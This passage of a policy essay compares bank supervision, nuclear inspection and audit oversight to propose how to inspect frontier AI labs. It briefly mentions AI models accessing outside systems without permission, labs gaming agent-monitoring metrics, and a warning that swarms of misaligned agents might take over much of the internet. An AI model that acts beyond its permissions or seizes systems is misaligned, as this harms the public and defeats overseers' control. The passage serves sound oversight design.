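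Yet the clearest warning was a failure of process. When SVB's models gave unwelcome results, its managers changed the assumptions and left the bank's investments much as they were. A supervisor who ignored process would have missed this. Examiners needed to treat a bad model as a sign that the bank might be losing money it had not counted, and then find out how much. Instead, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, they kept the management rating satisfactory because SVB's finances looked strong and its weaknesses had not yet caused any harm. An examiner could make the same mistake at an AI lab that has careless controls but no serious accidents so far.

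Slow escalation explains more than any of the other three explanations. Better rules would have given supervisors an earlier reason to act, but supervisors did not act on the reasons they already had. As late as January 2023, staff noted that the liquidity rating might go up or down depending on whether deposits kept leaving, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*.

Tarullo thinks the problem goes beyond SVB. Supervisors now exist mainly, he says, to catch banks that comply with the rules while defeating their purpose, and SVB, which reported capital well above the minimum, was a clear example. Banks complain when supervisors are too strict, but nobody outside can tell when they are too lax, so most of the pressure on supervisors is to be lenient. Tarullo admits that case studies of failures leave out the banks that supervisors saved, and that decisions look worse in hindsight.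 But SVB, Signature and First Republic were among the 30 largest American banks, and they failed within two months of one another. Even if supervision usually reduces risk, as the research suggests, it was not reliable enough to prevent those failures.

### Would publication have saved the bank?

Publishing ratings spreads examiners' mistakes as well as their knowledge, and publishing SVB's would have made things worse at first. Until August 2022, depositors would have read that the bank was satisfactory overall and, for most of that time, that its liquidity was strong. Even after the downgrade, its capital had the top grade.

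Publishing the findings would have been more useful, especially in November 2021. Interest rates had not yet begun to rise, so SVB could have sold bonds without large losses if depositors had become nervous. By August 2022 the same news might well have started the run. An earlier run could still have led to smaller losses than waiting did, because the Federal Reserve made two more large rate increases that autumn, which further reduced the value of SVB's bonds. But it might also have spread to other banks, as the run in March 2023 did.

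The losses on SVB's bonds had been public for months, yet the large depositors, who were able to leave, stayed until the bank announced that it needed capital and then all left at once. This is a problem for the reply to Hill. Published findings might still have put pressure on the supervisors, who would have had to explain why the same problems remained open year after year.

Secrecy limited supervisors in at least one way. SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised the bank. According to ABA Banking Journal, senior officials considered removing him from the board while discussing the downgrade, but decided against it because his removal might reveal the bank's condition to the market.

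### What could trigger action at an AI lab?

SVB's supervisors could always find a reason to wait for the next examination. A trigger prevents this by setting in advance what happens when a measure crosses a threshold. But prompt corrective action, which is triggered by reported capital, did not help with SVB because its reported capital looked fine. The required liquidity stress tests did show the problem, but supervisors explained the result away. A trigger therefore needs an accurate measure and a consequence that follows unless a named official decides otherwise and records why.

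AI has no agreed equivalent of a bank's capital ratio, which is an imperfect measure of the bank's risk of failure but one that everyone calculates in much the same way. A lab's risks are much harder to measure consistently. Even METR and Anthropic interpret the evidence on Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research differently. A regulator could not safely attach an automatic penalty to such a threshold.

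An authority could start by acting on events and missed deadlines, which are easier to verify than levels of risk. It might require a lab to suspend internal use of a model that accesses an outside system without permission, or of any model whose monitoring has had a serious flaw for more than 30 days. It could also order a suspension if a lab refuses to hand over records. These triggers would miss a dangerous model that had not yet done anything wrong, so examiners would still need discretion to act earlier.

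Labs would also have a reason to game the triggers. A lab required to monitor 95 per cent of what its AI agents do could reach that figure by excluding some agents from the calculation instead of monitoring more. SVB did something similar when it changed its assumptions about how long depositors would stay. The authority should therefore define the measures itself, and labs should need its approval to change them.

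False alarms are costly, but a trigger can be worthwhile even if most alarms are false. Suppose, using invented figures, that a two-week pause costs $500 million and prevents $100 billion of damage whenever the danger is real. The pause is worth it if more than one alarm in 200 is genuine. If the lab would bear only $10 billion of that damage, it would want at least one in 20 to be genuine before pausing voluntarily. When the share of genuine alarms falls between those two thresholds, a lab acting in its own interest will carry on when it should pause. This gap exists whenever most of the harm would fall on other people.

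### Acting before the next model

Bank supervision is slow compared with AI development. SVB failed 16 months after the new team issued its first liquidity findings. In September 2026 Amodei warned that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to 凤凰网. If he is roughly right, an authority as slow as SVB's supervisors could still be drafting its memorandum when the damage happened. A lab can also train and deploy a model between annual examinations, so examiners might issue a finding about a model that the lab had already replaced.

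Rules that start late cause a similar delay. The Federal Reserve was due to run its first stress test of SVB in 2024, more than two years after the bank became large enough to need one. Supervisors also assembled their larger team only after the bank had reached that size. If an AI law used only the previous year's revenue or computing power to decide which labs to cover, examiners might arrive after a fast-growing lab had trained its first dangerous model. They would do better to start when a lab plans a training run above the threshold.

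An authority could also separate the power to interrupt from the power to punish. An examiner at the lab could halt one model or training run for 72 hours. The order would then lapse unless senior officials renewed it. The examiner would need less evidence than a fine requires, because a mistake would delay the lab by only three days. The law would have to say what justifies a halt and let the lab appeal quickly. Otherwise an official could use repeated short halts to favour a competitor or extract political concessions.

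Closing a lab would be harder than closing a bank. The California regulator could shut SVB the morning after the run because the FDIC was ready to take charge of its deposits. No agency is ready to take over a frontier lab's computers, guard its model weights and keep monitoring AI agents already running. If the government dismissed the staff who understood the monitoring, it could make a dangerous model harder to control. An authority with the power to close labs would need to decide in advance which staff would stay, who would hold the weights and which systems to switch off first.

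## Can resident inspection be combined with public findings?

Resident inspection can be combined with public findings. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978 and publishes most of what they find. The nuclear industry's own body also grades the same plants in secret, but it has no legal powers. The regulator of American auditors publishes part of each inspection report immediately and keeps the rest secret only if the firm fixes its problems within a year. A law for AI labs could use elements of all three.

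### The NRC's resident inspectors

Every American nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors. There were about 150 in 2022, including some at fuel factories and construction sites, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*. The inspectors visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and check that the plant has fixed known problems. Employees can bring them safety concerns directly.

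The regulation that gives resident inspectors access (reproduced by FindLaw, 2025) requires the plant to provide a rent-free office where nobody can see or overhear the inspector. The plant must also give the inspector immediate access equivalent to a regular employee's, and its staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. A law for AI labs could copy most of this, but it would also have to cover access to computer systems, where most of a lab's work happens.

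Residents usually live near the plant, so the NRC discourages them from socializing with its employees and limits how long they can stay. The limit was five years in 1997, when NRC staff thought it had helped to keep inspectors objective but were already planning to raise it to seven (NRC, 1997). In September 2025 the commission raised it to ten because it had trouble filling the posts (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (Hanson, 2025) explains that forcing inspectors to move house every seven years made it hard to recruit and keep them. The limit has doubled in 28 years for reasons that have little to do with capture. An AI authority with even fewer candidates would face the same pressure to extend its limit.

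The rules on objectivity also have gaps. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) investigated a resident who had served at one plant, worked for several years on matters involving its operator, and then become resident at the operator's neighbouring plant. This broke no rule, but the investigators found that one NRC manual capped a tour at seven years while another, revised in 2024, allowed repeated tours at the same site. A simpler safeguard is to send residents to other sites for short periods. The NRC (2026) requires residents at fuel plants to spend at least a week each year inspecting another site.

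### From a colour to a consequence

Inspectors' findings receive one of four colours: Green (very low safety significance), White (low), Yellow (moderate) or Red (high). For many findings, the colour depends on how much the problem raised the estimated chance of damage to the reactor core. Green means an increase of less than one in a million per year, and Red means more than one in 10,000. Every quarter, operators also report performance indicators such as unplanned shutdowns, and these receive colours too.

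The NRC then places each reactor in one of five columns of a public table called the Action Matrix. The version below simplifies the rules in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026).

| Column | What puts a reactor there | What normally follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings that the operator identified itself | Routine inspection |
| 2 | Other White results | An extra inspection of the operator's diagnosis and repairs |
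| 3 | One Yellow result | A broader inspection and a public meeting with senior NRC staff |
| 4 | Several Yellow results or one Red | A major inspection, an outside review of safety culture, a meeting with the commissioners and written commitments to improve |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | The reactor shuts down |

Staff can depart from the table only with the approval of the agency's top official, who must tell the commissioners. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors could keep postponing a decision in private, whereas the NRC's staff would have to postpone one while a public website showed the reactor's column.

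The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), a campaigning group that often criticises the NRC, used ten years of these ratings to identify the reactors that had spent the most time outside the top column. It also described an Arizona plant whose owner dismissed its first poor results as isolated events and statistical anomalies. The poor results brought more inspectors, who found more problems, and the owner replaced the plant's senior managers as its rating fell. We cannot tell from one case how much publicity contributed, because the extra inspections would have put pressure on the owner anyway. But outsiders could follow the plant's rating as it fell, whereas depositors cannot see their bank's supervisory ratings.

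In 2004 the commission decided to withhold the details of security findings because they could help an attacker, according to the NRC's *Action Matrix*. Security still counts towards a reactor's column in the matrix, and the NRC publishes the cover letters of security inspection reports.

### Has the system made plants safer?

The yearly number of events that could have led to a serious accident fell by about 60 per cent between 2000 and 2024, according to *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026). Emergency reactor shutdowns since 2020 have been about half as frequent as in the early 2000s. The average yearly number of findings worse than Green has been about 70 per cent lower since 2015 than before.

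These measures are better than any available for AI labs, but they do not show what caused the improvement. King attributes much of the fall in serious findings to plant changes that made any one equipment failure less dangerous. The NRC had also graded plants publicly before 2000, under a system it replaced because people considered it inconsistent, highly subjective and opaque. The new system's main change was clearer grading rules rather than publicity.

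Even with clear rules, a public rating is only as reliable as the inspections behind it. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a thin inner lining to hold back the coolant. The damage had built up over years while resident inspectors were on site, and the plant's public indicators had been green.

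A regulator that publishes reports can still have dealings with industry that the public doesn't see. The inspector general found that NRC managers met privately with industry representatives in August 2019 and discussed the agency's experiments on electrical faults that can start fires. The representatives asked the NRC to stop the experiments, citing flaws in the test procedures, and a manager stopped them the same day. The NRC later ran them under essentially the same procedures, at an extra cost of about $377,000.

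### What the NRC changed in 2025 and 2026

In March 2026 the commission approved the largest cut in inspections since the system began. The 38 per cent reduction takes a typical site with two reactors from about 2,012 inspection hours a year to roughly 1,250. The two resident inspectors stay. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that a team of engineers will now inspect each site every three years, rather than every year as NRC staff had proposed. Some other inspections will happen remotely.

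The meaning of the public table also changed. White findings no longer move a reactor out of the top column if the operator identifies them itself. This rewards operators for looking for problems, but it puts a reactor with a known weakness in the same column as one without. Several White findings can no longer move a reactor from column 2 to column 3. Inspectors will write up fewer findings of very low significance, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, although operators must still fix every breach of the rules.

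The NRC (2026) reported that, for 2025, 90 of 95 reactors were in the top column, five were in the second and none was lower. Comparisons with later years will be harder, because a better result could come from the new rules rather than better performance. Bank findings have the same problem, but the NRC published its rule changes and the reasons for them. It may not do so for future changes. The commission has let staff make most of them without a vote, and according to Morgan Lewis, staff may announce them in notes that are not always public.

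The commission also told staff to assess the combined effect of the changes, and expects them to finish in December 2028 (Herrera 2026, *Staff Requirements*). Staff must then review the NRC's agreement with the industry's own safety body.

### Secret grades from the industry itself

That body is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the electricity companies set up in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team spends a couple of weeks watching people work and gives the plant a grade from 1 (best) to 5. INPO does not publish its grades or reports. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily, partly because INPO might otherwise stop sharing them.

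In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained why companies take INPO seriously even though it cannot fine them or close a plant. After Three Mile Island, they realised that another accident anywhere might turn the public against every plant in the country, so each company had a strong interest in how the worst one behaved. At an annual meeting, INPO showed the companies' chief executives how their plants compared, and those with poor grades had to face the others. Companies also have a financial incentive, because the industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums.

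Rees also described how this pressure can fail. INPO warned the Philadelphia Electric Company for years about its Peach Bottom plant, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a severe criticism of its management, and the chairman and president soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on the NRC's power in the background. Peach Bottom supports this conclusion, because INPO's secret criticism had the most effect after the public regulator had acted.

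The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended in 2011 that oil companies create a similar institute. It also wanted a stronger government regulator, which the institute would supplement rather than replace. The commission saw that co-operation would be harder for oil companies, which compete and guard their technology, than for the electricity companies of 1979, most of which had local monopolies.

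AI labs are closer to oil companies in this respect. A chief executive might enjoy seeing a rival get a 4 and use it to recruit the rival's staff. An accident at one lab could still bring restrictions on all of them, so they have some reason to want the weakest lab to improve. But a lab that expects to win the race may care more about its lead than about the industry's reputation. INPO's methods would work better for sharing safety lessons between labs than as the only check on them.

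### Half public, half secret

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after Enron's collapse, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The PCAOB is legally a private nonprofit overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but firms cannot refuse its inspections. The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year.

The public part of each report describes audits in which the firm signed off a company's accounts without enough evidence, but does not name the company. The secret part criticizes the firm's quality control, such as poor training or weak supervision of junior staff. If the firm does not fix these problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months, the board publishes the criticisms. The PCAOB (2026) did this with two reports on 1 September and had done it with another in March.

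Publication can take much longer than 12 months, because the PCAOB has to judge the firm's fixes and the firm can ask the SEC to review that judgment. The board finished a report on Deloitte in May 2008 and published the confidential part in October 2011. Deloitte was the first of the Big Four, the largest accounting firms, to have this part of a report published, and by then some of the criticisms described work more than four years old.

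Research suggests that the inspections improved audits. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the 2002 law, that they had been worse than those who stayed, and that their former clients then got stricter auditors. Lamoreaux (2016) found that foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail, and to report weaknesses in the client's financial controls, than auditors in countries that refused inspections. Aobdia and Shroff (2017) found that foreign auditors gained 4 to 6 per cent in market share after the PCAOB published reports on them, so clients seemed to value the inspections.

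The effect of the threat of publication is harder to isolate. Nagy (2014) found that audit firms lost market share after the board published their quality control problems, which gives other firms a reason to meet the deadline. But all inspected firms face both inspection and the threat, so these studies cannot show how much worse the firms would have done if the secret part could never be published. The threat may also be weaker for the biggest firms, since multinational companies have few other auditors to choose from. The same may be true for frontier AI labs, whose customers also have few alternatives.

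Pressure from inspections can also encourage cheating. KPMG had been doing badly in PCAOB inspections, and from 2015 it obtained confidential lists of which audits would be inspected. It had help from former PCAOB staff it had hired and from a current PCAOB employee. KPMG reviewed some of those audits again before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 it paid the SEC a $50 million penalty. An AI authority would need to guard its inspection plans as carefully as the labs' secrets.

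Recent results have improved fast enough to raise suspicion. The share of inspected Big Four audits with serious deficiencies fell from 26 per cent in 2023 to 20 per cent in 2024, and then dropped sharply again. At BDO, a smaller firm, it fell from 60 per cent to about 34 per cent in a year, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. That is 18 of 30 audits and then 10 of 29, so chance may explain part of BDO's improvement, but it is a poor explanation for the Big Four's. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds of a random drop that large at 1 in 14,000. Either audits or inspections must have changed, and the PCAOB has not explained which. Outsiders could make this calculation because the figures for each firm are public, whereas nobody outside the Federal Reserve could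 do the same for an individual bank.

The inspections may well have changed, because the PCAOB has been under political pressure. In 2025 a draft House bill proposed abolishing it and moving its work to the SEC, according to CPA Practice Advisor. It was not abolished, but the SEC later removed four of the five board members and cut the budget, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The mostly new board plans to concentrate inspections on each firm's overall quality control. This may be sensible, but the law keeps that subject secret for the first 12 months, so the public could learn less even if inspections improve, unless the reports change too.

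### A public rating with a secret annex

An AI authority could copy the NRC and publish a grade for each lab in areas such as training, internal use of models, security and safety decisions. A confidential annex would hold the details that could help a thief or a competitor. Customers, investors and legislators could compare labs, and the authority would have to explain why it had not acted on a poor grade. If it also published a table of the consequences of poor grades, like the NRC's Action Matrix, outsiders could more easily see when it had failed to act.

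The authority would lose some candour from lab staff, who would know that their answers could lower a public grade. It would also struggle to make the grades objective. The NRC can base its colour grades on an estimated chance of core damage. AI has no such measure, so early grades would probably be subjective, like those the NRC abandoned, unless they were first based on things examiners can verify, such as missed repair deadlines.

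The annex could also grow until readers could learn almost nothing from the rating. The NRC assesses nuclear plants in seven areas, and its findings are largely public in all of them except security. But when METR assessed Anthropic's research speed in autumn 2026, Anthropic removed most of the best evidence. The law could require the authority to justify each passage it withholds and to have a second team of examiners confirm that the annex supports the rating.

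### Publication after a deadline for repair

Under the PCAOB's model, a lab would have a set time to correct a problem before the finding became public. The lab could be frank about a problem it meant to solve, and it would have a reason to solve it quickly. The PCAOB allows twelve months, which is too long for AI because labs replace their models so quickly. A 60-day limit for serious flaws would be more useful, provided the authority had to announce any extension it granted.

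The public gives up knowing about problems that labs fix on time, including some that could have caused a disaster. It also has to trust the authority's judgment that a repair worked. A lab might do just enough to satisfy the examiners by day 59.

Publishing an unrepaired flaw in a lab's security might help criminals, unlike publishing that an accounting firm trains its staff badly. The authority should therefore publish an overdue security finding only in outline, naming the lab, the type of problem and how late the repair is. It could release the technical details after the repair, including those of findings that a lab fixes on time, which the PCAOB never publishes.

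### Full reports for a committee of the legislature

Examiners could withhold their reports from the public but send them in full to a small committee of elected members with security-cleared staff. Congress already oversees the intelligence agencies in roughly this way. The committee could ask why findings had stayed open. Nobody outside the Federal Reserve could ask that about the 31 open findings at Silicon Valley Bank. Competitors would learn much less than they would from published reports, and voters' elected representatives would still know what the examiners had found.

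However, those representatives could seldom tell voters what they had learned. They might lack the expertise to challenge an examiner, and some would take campaign money from the industry. Every extra reader also makes a leak more likely.

A committee is more useful if it can publish as a last resort. In 2016 the consultancy Promontory gave Britain's Financial Conduct Authority a report on how the bank RBS had treated small businesses in financial difficulty. It found that inappropriate treatment was widespread. The regulator published only a summary, but Parliament's Treasury Committee demanded the full report and published it in February 2018. An AI law could give a committee the same power but require a vote by members of more than one party, after a hearing at which the lab and the security agencies could object.

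### Private evaluators who report to a state examiner

Promontory's work for the regulator is also an example of a private firm gathering information for an examiner. British financial regulators can require a company to admit an outside expert and pay for the review, and they can choose the expert themselves. Leicht proposes something similar for AI labs in the United States. Teams from groups such as METR would work inside each lab, investigate incidents and report to the government, which would decide what to do.

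Leicht argues that the government lacks the expertise to do this itself, and that evaluators already know how labs work and have the trust of lab staff. Private groups could also serve whichever department ends up in charge of AI, so the skills would not be lost in a political fight over which one that is. Leicht thinks private evaluators would be less intrusive in a company's offices than government officials.

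This design would use scarce evaluators well, and labs could no longer send them away. Someone other than the lab would have to choose and pay the evaluators, as in Gujarat. Leicht accepts that evaluators may still become too friendly with a lab, and that the government would need some expertise of its own to oversee them. Without that expertise, examiners would have to trust reports they could not understand.

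Leicht would start by having the White House tell the labs what it wants, without a new law. That would be quick, but a president could use the arrangement to favour one lab or ignore a warning about another, and no court or legislature would have set the terms. Lab staff might also say less to evaluators they saw as government informants, and the evaluators would lose some of the trust that made them useful.

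If the evaluators reported only to the state, the public could lose the most, because METR's published work is now one of the few outside sources on what happens inside labs. The law could let evaluators publish their own conclusions 30 days after giving them to the examiner. The examiner could remove dangerous details but not the conclusions, and would know that readers would soon ask what the government had done about them.
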